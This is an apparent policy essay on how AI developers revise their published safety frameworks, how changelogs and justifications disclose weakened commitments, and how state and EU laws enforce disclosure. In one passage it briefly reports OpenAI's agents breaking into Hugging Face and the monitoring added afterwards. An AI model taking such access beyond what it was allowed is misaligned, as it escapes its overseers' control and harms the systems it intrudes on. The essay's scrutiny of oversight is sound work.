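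Stelling and colleagues also describe a revision to xAI's framework. An early draft contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the following month, no longer contained the draft's thresholds. The timing doesn't show that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, and a draft is weaker evidence of a promise than a final policy.

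Stelling and colleagues use a scoring scale with only seven steps, from 0% to 100%, so a developer can weaken a commitment slightly without losing any points. Zhu's method counts every material change equally, whether a developer has cancelled its external testing or delayed a report.

Zhu agrees with Stelling and colleagues that xAI and DeepMind mostly weakened their existing commitments. In the same two revisions, Zhu found 17 weakenings and 10 strengthenings by xAI, and 17 weakenings and 7 strengthenings by DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues list only changes that lowered scores, so their comparison leaves out the improvements. The two findings are also not fully independent, because Zhu used examples from that comparison to calibrate the coding.

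Both studies examine finished revisions. The Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower, by contrast, is a running log. The organization's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes it as a public dashboard of changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. Continuous monitoring is particularly useful when a developer replaces a file without changing its version number.

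A log can't show how common silent changes are unless it also counts the announced ones, and Zhu notes that the Watchtower has no defined measure of this and no test of how reliably its entries are coded. Anyone with both versions of a framework can check a reported edit, but checking a reported violation requires evidence of what the company did and an interpretation of its promise. The Midas Project also argues for stronger outside control of safety frameworks, so readers should check its accusations as carefully as they would check a developer's account of its own revision.

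## Justifications, lists of changes and marked-up texts

A developer that revises its safety framework can publish its reasons, a list of the changes that says whether each one strengthens or weakens a commitment, or a marked-up text showing every edit. The three US state laws require only the new text and the reasons. Readers need to know what the developer decided before they can use its reasons to debate the decision. Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker.

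### What each form lets a reader check

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six. A justification would explain that the shorter interval had pushed staff to test often instead of thoroughly. A list of changes would state that the interval had doubled and the commitment was now weaker. A marked-up text would show "three" crossed out and "six" inserted.

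| Form | What a reader can check | What a reader may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Whether the reasons are sound and fit the evidence | Which commitments changed, and by how much |
| List of changes | Whether each listed change appears in the texts and has the direction the developer claims | Why the developer made the change, and what it left off the list |
| Redline | Whether the developer's description omits any edit to the document | Which edits matter, which way they move, and why |

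Anthropic gave the same brief reason for two edits in 2026 but published a redline for only one. It revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", first in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and then, on 8 June, in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it publishes under SB 53. That wording doesn't show whether the threshold went up or down. Readers can find out for the policy from the redline linked on Anthropic's website, but they can't compare the two versions of the compliance framework because Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier one.

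Even with a redline, the direction of a change can be hard to see. In version 3.0 of the policy, the threshold for automated AI research applied to a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified the rate of improvement and said the edit didn't significantly change the policy's substance. But AI progress also depends on computing power, so researchers could become twice as productive without doubling the rate of progress. The threshold therefore rose for anyone who had read the old text as referring to productivity. According to Zhu, Anthropic didn't state the direction of two other changes in the same revision in any of its documents.

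Without a list of changes, readers also can't easily check a developer's general assurances. When Anthropic introduced version 2.0, it said it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But it had replaced its 2023 promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu counts this as a weakening that Anthropic didn't announce. Anthropic could answer that its interim measures had to give the same level of assurance, but readers could have judged that for themselves if the changelog had included the change.

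### Anthropic's case for version 3.0

Anthropic gave its fullest justification when it rewrote its framework in February 2026 and removed its promise to pause unilaterally. In a post on its website, Anthropic began by saying it had hoped the first policy's strict requirements would push its own staff to build safeguards, and that rivals would adopt similar policies. It had also hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and that governments would be helping to provide the most demanding safeguards by the time they were due.

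The company judged that its first two hopes had largely come true. It had built better filters to meet its ASL-3 standard, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It gave three reasons for thinking that the rest of the plan had failed:

- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.
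- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic wrote that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had gained little traction at the US federal level.
- **The later safeguards might be impossible for one company.** It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which describes security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

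Anthropic also said it had rejected the option of defining its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, because it thought this would undermine the intended spirit of the policy.

The post doesn't mention the promise to pause. Anthropic describes the main change as separating its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says it is adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". Anthropic is clearer in the introduction to the new policy, where it explains that it had previously promised to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, and that it no longer promises this because pausing alone could leave the world less safe. The changelog entry for version 3.0 only refers readers to the post.

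Anthropic gave the press a plainer account than it gave in its post. Firstpost reported that the company had confirmed it would no longer keep its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment, and had cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation in a statement to Business Insider. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In the post, Anthropic said little about competitors and summarized the problem as the ambiguity, the politics and the difficulty of the safeguards.

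Both explanations can be true, but they imply different conditions for restoring the promise. Better tests would be a reason to restore it if ambiguous tests were the main problem. They would make little difference if the main problem was competition, in which case the promise should return only when rivals make a similar one.

Anthropic's evidence also doesn't fully support its conclusion. RAND's finding suggests that Anthropic couldn't meet the highest security standard alone. The old policy already covered that case by requiring the company to stop if it couldn't provide the required safeguards. The finding therefore supports dropping the promise only if stopping would do more harm than continuing without the safeguards. To argue that it would, Anthropic relies on a scenario in which careless developers overtake a careful one. The scenario is plausible, but the company offers no evidence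 about how much a pause of a given length would help those developers or set back safety research.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments that it considered reasonable. But he thought that breaking the commitments officially showed more integrity than breaking them silently later, and was especially preferable to quietly changing the policy just before a release.

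A critic who opposed the decision knew what to attack and gave Anthropic credit for admitting it, which is some evidence that publishing reasons is useful even when they don't persuade people. However, candour about one large change can draw attention away from smaller ones. In the same rewrite, Anthropic removed its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger protection, without giving a reason.

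### Lists with missing entries

OpenAI included a numbered list of twelve changes when it published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Item 11 covers the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Readers could learn from this item which commitment had become more flexible and when OpenAI might use that flexibility. They could then look up the clause and judge whether its conditions were strict enough.

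The list also leaves out the footnote exempting many derived models from additional safeguards and the loss of a firm promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access. A numbered list can mislead readers in a way that a vague essay doesn't, because twelve numbered items look like a complete record. Zhu found 32 material changes to existing commitments in that revision, 30 of which weakened or removed a commitment.

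OpenAI could have avoided this by stating that the list included only the main changes. A stricter rule would require developers to state that no commitment outside the list had changed materially. An outsider could disprove that claim with one counterexample, so the developer would have a reason to check the whole text first.

Developers sometimes describe a change in words that convey only their approval of it. When Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities, readers couldn't have guessed that it had removed the only number from one of them. "Refined", "clarified" and "updated" have the same weakness. Quoting the old and new definitions would have made the entry only slightly longer and let readers judge whether the new one was sharper.

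A developer can also describe a change accurately but incompletely. Naver, a South Korean technology company, announced in July 2026 that it had replaced "a single performance-based criterion" with separate criteria for context, use case and impact. Its earlier framework had aimed for quarterly evaluations, with an extra one if a system's performance had increased sixfold. Readers of the announcement would learn that Naver had dropped the performance criterion, but probably not that it had also dropped the quarterly schedule. Zhu still counts the change as announced.

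### Revisions after the Hugging Face breach

In August 2026, the month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and explained why before publishing the new version. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the main reason was that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds the document had first outlined, and much of the text dated from 2023. OpenAI added that it was tightening its standards generally, not only because of the breach.

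By then OpenAI had changed some of its practices. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, it had isolated risky workloads from networks and built a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. It now required enhanced monitoring for advanced models that can use external tools. But it was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

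With early notice like this, outsiders know what to look for and have time to object. But they can't yet check the reasons against a text, and a new practice isn't necessarily a commitment. If OpenAI never wrote the 30-minute target into its framework, it could later abandon the target without modifying the framework. A list of changes for the rewritten framework would need to show which August measures had become commitments. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI promised to clarify the rule on misalignment safeguards, so the list should also cover that rule.

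In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed principles for AI legislation in November and said that the company had taken voluntary first steps towards following them, "steps which we hope to formalize over time". Until Anthropic formalises a step in its framework, the state laws wouldn't require it to justify dropping that step.

In October 2026 Anthropic revised a companion document, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and explained the changes more usefully than it had for its compliance framework. The Roadmap contains public goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments. One was to build an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. On 19 October the company removed this goal because it had been completed.

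Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of a goal that Anthropic removed, along with the date it was set, its target date of 1 January 2027 and the reason for its removal. It also explains that Anthropic compared an automated system with the bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September. Because the old wording is still there, readers can check whether Anthropic completed the goal it had set. They can see, for example, that the goal covered filters against chemical and biological weapons, while the bounties in the comparison tested filters against biological weapons, and ask whether that difference matters.

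A company has little reason to hide a goal it has met, so the format still needs testing on one that Anthropic abandons. Anthropic promised to keep past Roadmaps online. In version 3.0 of its policy, it also said it would try to avoid making its goals less ambitious simply because it couldn't achieve them. An account of an abandoned goal in the same format would show readers whether Anthropic had kept to that aim.

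### What a justification should contain

Four criteria would make the justification that SB 53 requires useful to someone trying to tell whether a developer has learned something or loosened its standards:

- **The change:** the old rule and the new one, described precisely enough for a reader to find both.
- **The evidence:** what the developer learned that prompted the change, including any results that point the other way.
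- **The effect on risk:** whether the developer expects the risk to rise, fall or stay the same, and why.
- **The alternatives:** at least one narrower change that the developer considered, and why it wasn't enough.

The last criterion may be the least familiar to developers, but it can be informative. Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late before it doubled the testing interval to six months. A week's grace period would have solved the lateness but not the rushed testing, which was Anthropic's other reason for the change. If the company had discussed that option, readers would have seen that the case for six months depended on the quality of the tests and not on the missed deadline.

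Experience with company law suggests that a duty to explain often produces little information unless someone sets a standard for the explanations. Under a "comply or explain" code of corporate governance, a listed company may depart from a recommendation, such as having different people as chair and chief executive, if it gives its reasons. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studied 245 British companies between 1998 and 2004 and found that those departing from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations. In a 2011 green paper on corporate governance, the European Commission reported that companies gave insufficient explanations for more than 60% of their departures from recommendations.

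The comparison is imperfect, because those companies were explaining why they differed from an outside code, while an AI developer explains why it changed its own rules. A developer's explanation may also attract more attention, since only a few companies publish frameworks. But the companies' explanations weren't consistently informative, even though shareholders could respond to a poor one by selling their shares or voting against directors. Most readers of a safety framework have less influence over the developer than shareholders do.

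Anthropic's account of version 3.0 would partly meet most of the criteria.

| Criterion | What Anthropic provided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The change | A general description of looser unilateral commitments; no mention of the pause in the post | Partly met |
| The evidence | RAND's finding on security and ambiguous results on biological risk; nothing on how rivals would respond to a pause | Partly met |
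| The effect on risk | An argument that a lone pause could make the world less safe; no estimate of how the revision would affect the risk from Anthropic's own models | Mostly unmet |
| The alternatives | A rejected option of setting easy standards; no discussion of a pause with a time limit | Partly met |

The same revision introduced Anthropic's Risk Reports, which Anthropic could cite to dispute the third result. But a report on the current level of risk doesn't show how much of that risk comes from the change of policy.

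Even a short justification can do better on some of these points. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it used a single paragraph in the changelog to quote the old exclusion for insiders, state the new one and explain why it thought the effect on risk was small. The paragraph contained no test evidence and no alternatives, but it showed readers exactly what had changed. By contrast, the compliance framework's June 2026 entry, about tracking "the threat model of concern", identifies a threshold but meets none of the other criteria, though it might still satisfy SB 53.

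### Zhu's proposed duty and a sample entry

Zhu argues that lawmakers require the wrong disclosures, because a reader may not learn from them what happened to a particular commitment. A developer can satisfy the state laws by explaining the general theme of a revision, and the EU Code with a changelog that describes how broad groups of commitments changed. Zhu's enumeration duty would require the developer to list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that a reader can check against the text.

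Here is how an entry might look for one change in Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which the company's account described only in part:

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Commitment | When to reassess models for dangerous capabilities |
| Version 2.2 | A comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements |
| Version 3.0, section 3.1 | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus a published discussion when Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those in the last report |
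| What changed | The trigger |
| Direction | Weaker: the company's judgement replaces a numerical trigger |
| Reason | To be supplied by the developer |

Readers who can compare the old and new rules can judge for themselves whether the label is accurate. Anthropic could argue that the change was mixed, because a Risk Report covers every publicly released model and can come after only three months. A critic could reply that the interval can still be as long as six months, and that a sudden jump in capability used to trigger a new assessment automatically.

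Zhu says that a redline would satisfy the duty "mechanically". That seems too lenient, since the duty includes stating the direction of each change and a redline doesn't do that. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but those wouldn't fully meet the duty as Zhu describes it. The developer should publish both a redline and a list of changes, so that readers can see which edits matter and check whether the list omits any.

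The list of changes should also cover promises that a developer moves to another document, as Anthropic did with its promise of security audits, because a redline of the framework would show them only as deletions.

### Objections to the duty

The most practical objection to listing every material change is the amount of work. If each entry takes about 100 words, the 86 material changes in Anthropic's rewrite would need about 8,600 words, which is less than the 14,000-plus words the company wrote about the revision. Other developers would have to write more than they do now. OpenAI's 42 changes would need about 4,200 words instead of roughly 2,000, and Microsoft's 21 would need about 2,100 instead of 291. New commitments, which made up 151 of the 392 changes that Zhu compared with developers' accounts, would need less space because they have no earlier wording to quote.

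Finding the changes would take longer than describing them. If Zhu is right that changelog writers mostly record the changes they intended, someone would have to compare the two versions sentence by sentence. But a developer that did this before approving a revision might discover that an editor had accidentally weakened a safeguard, and could restore it. Spending a few days of staff time on that check is a small burden for a company with annual revenue above $500 million.

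Developers and critics will also disagree about whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment. Zhu's results suggest that these disagreements may be manageable. Two other AI models coded a sample of 50 entries by whether each commitment had been kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added, and each scored 0.92 for agreement with Zhu, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, all three sets of codes came from the same family of models that had helped with the original coding, or from Zhu's own rules. None of the coders had a commercial interest in the answer, whereas a developer's lawyers might label every doubtful change "mixed" or "clarified".

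A rule could limit this by requiring a developer that chooses "mixed" to say which part is stronger and which is weaker. For a clarification, the developer would have to state the reading it was ruling out. Anthropic did so in version 3.1 when it explained that its threshold referred to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. Readers could work out from that explanation who would regard the edit as a weakening.

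A developer could also technically comply while hiding the important changes among trivial ones. Zhu warns that a redline can mark every edit without flagging the material ones. The problem is worst for a complete rewrite, where nearly every line would be marked. A long list has the same weakness, since a reader who sees forty new commitments first may not reach the removed safeguard. The simplest remedy is a fixed order, with removed and weakened commitments first, then moved ones, then improvements.

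The developer would still decide which changes were material enough to list. It could leave out a weakened promise by calling the edit stylistic, just as it can now avoid justifying a change by calling it immaterial. The redline would make the omission easier to notice, because the edit would appear there but not in the list. A reader could then ask the developer why it left the edit out.

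## How the duty is checked and enforced

State attorneys general enforce the revision duties in California, New York and Illinois, and the European Commission enforces the AI Act, which underlies the EU Code. Outsiders can often tell that a developer never justified a change to its framework. They have more difficulty proving that a justification came late, because the 30 days probably start when the company approves the change, and usually only insiders know that date. No enforcement action over a framework revision appears to be public in any of these jurisdictions.

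### What an enforcer must prove

An attorney general would first have to show that the law covers the company. Coverage depends on the company's computing power and revenue, which a private company may not publish. The attorney general would then have to prove four things about the revision.

| What the enforcer must prove | What outsiders can see | What usually takes internal records or a whistleblower |
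|---|---|---|
| The framework changed | The old and new texts, if someone kept the old one | New rules that staff follow but the company hasn't published |
| The change was material | The wording of each commitment before and after | How the old rule worked in practice |
| When the developer made the change | The date on the document and roughly when it appeared online | When the board approved the text and when staff first relied on it |
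| The text or justification came late or never | Whether each is online and roughly when it appeared | Little more, once the date of the change is known |

Suppose a developer's website shows its old framework on 1 March and a new one, with a justification, on 9 March. Anyone who saved both pages can show that the developer published the change between those dates. If the board approved the change on 20 January, the developer took 40 to 48 days to publish it and missed the deadline. If the board approved it on 28 February, the developer was well within the deadline. The saved pages are identical in both cases, so the attorney general would need the board's minutes or an employee who knew the approval date.

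A missing justification is easier to prove. Unless a new text takes effect at a later date, the developer has made the change by the day it publishes the text. The deadline has therefore passed 30 days after publication, whichever event started the 30-day period. The attorney general would still have to rule out that the justification was published elsewhere, but the company could settle that by providing a link.

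A judge would have to decide whether a change was material, since the statutes don't define "material." An attorney general would do best to start with a clear case, such as the deletion of a numerical limit, because losing a borderline case could lead to a narrow definition that protects other developers.

### Employees who know the dates

California gives some protection to employees who report a violation. A whistleblower can sue an employer that violates those protections and recover legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. But Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that relief is limited to injunctions and those fees, so an employee who lost a year's pay could not recover it under this law. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protections,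 according to a California State Assembly analysis, so an outside consultant who helped draft a changelog would not be covered.

The public may never learn of an employee's report, because California's *SB 53* exempts these reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of them, but ZwillGen notes that the information will be anonymised and aggregated.

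Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries to directors and officers. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so its attorney general may depend more on other states' investigations and on documents the office demands from the company.

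### Enforcers and penalties

| | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **California** | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| **New York** | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| **Illinois** | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| **EU** | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

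California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalizes a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists failing to publish or update a framework among the potential violations. Failing to publish a justification for a material change should count too, although a developer might argue that a justification is not a "document".

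Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a customer or watchdog group that finds a missing justification can complain but can't sue the developer under this section. New York's law (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) expressly states that it creates no private right of action. In Illinois, too, only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

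The state penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of $500 million, the lowest revenue at which the duty applies. California and New York lowered their maximum penalties before finalizing their laws. California's had been $10 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

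California's statute doesn't say whether each unjustified change counts as a separate violation. If a court counted them separately, a revision with 44 unjustified material changes could expose a developer to as much as $44 million in penalties, instead of $1 million. A developer that has written the duty into its own framework may also face a second claim for the same lapse. Anthropic's compliance framework repeats the 30-day deadline, so missing it would violate both the framework and the statute.

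Article 101 of the AI Act sets the EU's limit on fines, which the Commission gained the power to impose in August 2026. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. But the Code is voluntary, so a late changelog does not automatically violate the Act. The Commission would have to show that the delay breached one of the Act's own duties, or that the company withheld documents or supplied misleading ones when asked.

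State enforcers can also use the bans on false statements. New York's version prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it implements its framework or whether it complies with it, with the same good-faith exemption as California's. A developer that wrote "no other commitments changed" after deleting one would clearly risk violating the ban. The case would be much weaker if the developer published an incomplete changelog without saying it was complete. The good-faith exemption might also protect staff who honestly overlooked a change, even if the result misled readers.

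### Whether an auditor would check revisions

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires audits. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. The auditor checks the company's compliance with the Act's obligations and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, must have no financial conflicts. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report and send both to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

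Under that description, the audits cover revisions, because the Act requires developers to publish and justify material modifications. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* instead describes the audits as examining "model risks and mitigations", which might leave revisions out. The other law firms' description is more specific and more likely to be right.

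An auditor who tests staff only against the current framework would not learn of a commitment the company had already dropped. A better audit would start with the version in force a year earlier, compare it with every later version, and ask for the approval date and justification of each material change. An auditor with access to board minutes could establish when a change was approved, which outsiders can't. The auditor should also ask who in the company decides whether an edit is material, since a company with no procedure for deciding this will probably miss some material changes.

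The Act's standard is "substantial" compliance, so an auditor might excuse one late justification. If the published summary had to include the number of material changes and the number of late justifications, readers could judge for themselves.

According to the California State Assembly, a July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits, from 2030, of whether developers followed their own protocols. California dropped that requirement. In their November report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and co-authors defend SB 53 but write that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* argues for starting with transparency. Both arguments are much more persuasive if somebody checks what companies disclose.

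### xAI's four revisions

xAI shows how far an outsider can get with public evidence. Zhu looked for a changelog, version history, post or statement about each of its four revisions and found none.

| Date of the new version | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 August 2025 | 34 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| 30 December 2025 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
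| 30 June 2026 | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

xAI made the two earlier revisions before SB 53 took effect. The December version appeared two days before that date, under a new title that resembles the statute's term "frontier AI framework". A 30-day deadline counted from that version's date would have fallen in late January, so someone could argue that xAI still owed a justification. The better reading is that it didn't, because the duty applies to a developer that "makes" a modification, and the law was not yet in effect when xAI made this one.

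The June revision is the one an attorney general might ask about. The old and new texts are both available, and replacing the numerical limit on dishonesty with general criteria may well be a material change. If xAI adopted and published the new version on its stated date, the deadline was 30 July. Zhu was coding the revision in early September, more than a month later.

That doesn't establish a breach. One researcher can miss a page, and Zhu didn't count statements that employees made in a personal capacity. California's law requires the justification to be clear and conspicuous but doesn't expressly require it to be on the developer's website. The attorney general would also have to show that xAI met the law's size thresholds.

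xAI may have had a perfectly good reason for the June changes. The new text says that the company applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria", which is the vocabulary of the EU Code, so it may have rewritten its rules to fit European requirements. If it uses the document as its framework under the Code, it should also have given the AI Office a changelog that the public can't see. But readers have to guess at all of this, which is what a published justification is supposed to prevent. California's attorney general could probably resolve the matter by asking xAI where and when it published one.

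### Anthropic's withdrawn versions

Anthropic published a changelog for its compliance framework, but outsiders lack the earlier versions they would need to check it. Zhu found only version 2, of July 2026, on the company's portal and couldn't retrieve versions 1, 1.1 and 1.2.

Readers can still check parts of the changelog. According to the July entry, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research to match version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and anyone can compare the two current texts. The entry also lists "minor terminology corrections" in another section. Without version 1.2, nobody outside the company can tell whether those corrections were minor, or whether Anthropic made changes that the entry omits.

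The gap matters more for the March revision of the risk tiers, which may have made them stricter or looser. Nothing suggests that Anthropic withdrew the old versions to hide a change, and SB 53 doesn't require it to keep them online. The attorney general could ask the company for copies. The AI Office should already have them if Anthropic uses this document under the EU Code. Zhu points out that the office could compare successive frameworks for every signatory without new legal power.

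### Enforcement and guidance so far

As of November 2026, no lawsuit, settlement or fine over a framework revision appears to have become public, though an undisclosed investigation could be under way. The best-known accusation under SB 53, about GPT-5.3-Codex, concerned whether OpenAI had followed its framework. The revision duties in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect.

There also appears to be no official guidance on which changes are material or when the 30 days begin. Soon after SB 53 became law, Curl (2025) argued that its practical effect would depend on how officials defined its key terms. California's attorney general has limited power to define them by rule. Earlier drafts of the bill would have let the attorney general revise some definitions, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that lawmakers replaced this power with recommendations from the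 Department of Technology to the legislature. The first authoritative definition may therefore come from a court or from New York's new office.

Congress could make these questions moot by overriding the state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies overriding them as a stated goal of the US government, and Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes a bipartisan draft bill that was circulating in June. No such law appears to have passed by November, when Ziosi and co-authors wrote that the federal government was still working out how to govern frontier AI.

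### Archives, fingerprints and a register

The easiest improvement would be to require developers to keep every version of their frameworks online at a permanent address. At present, outsiders rely on copies that volunteers happen to save. Fourteen of the files Zhu collected came from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages. Its copies show that a text was online on a particular day, but it doesn't save every page, and two copies of the same page may be weeks apart.

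A digital fingerprint can show whether a saved file is the original. Zhu used a standard method called SHA-256, which turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a different string. If a developer had published the fingerprint of its framework in January, anyone with a copy in June could check whether it was the same file.

A fingerprint doesn't contain the text, so publishing one for each of Anthropic's withdrawn versions would let people authenticate a copy but not read a version that nobody had saved. It also doesn't show when the file existed unless someone independent recorded the date. Even trivial edits change the fingerprint. Microsoft once replaced its framework to repair broken text, including "lor" where the document should have read "low or", and Anthropic replaced a file with one that differed only by a line in the table of contents. When a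 fingerprint changes, someone still has to compare the files and decide whether the difference matters.

A public register would help most with enforcement. For each revision, a state office could post the new text, its fingerprint, the justification and the date it received them. A missing justification would show up as an empty field, so nobody would have to search a company's website and social media accounts to confirm that it hadn't published one.

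New York could fairly easily build a public register of frameworks. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires the state's new office to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, and it makes those developers pay the office's costs. The Act also lets the office consider requiring these developers to submit their frameworks. If the office imposed that requirement, it could add the frameworks to the same list, using the redacted versions that developers already have to publish so that the register wouldn't expose any new security details.

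Each developer should also have to state in the register when it approved the change and when it first relied on it. Outsiders can't currently see either date. A company that lied about them would be putting a false statement on file with a regulator, and an auditor or employee could later compare it with the company's minutes. A register would not reveal that staff had quietly stopped following a rule, or that unchanged text was being interpreted in a new way. Finding those changes would still require someone with access to the company.
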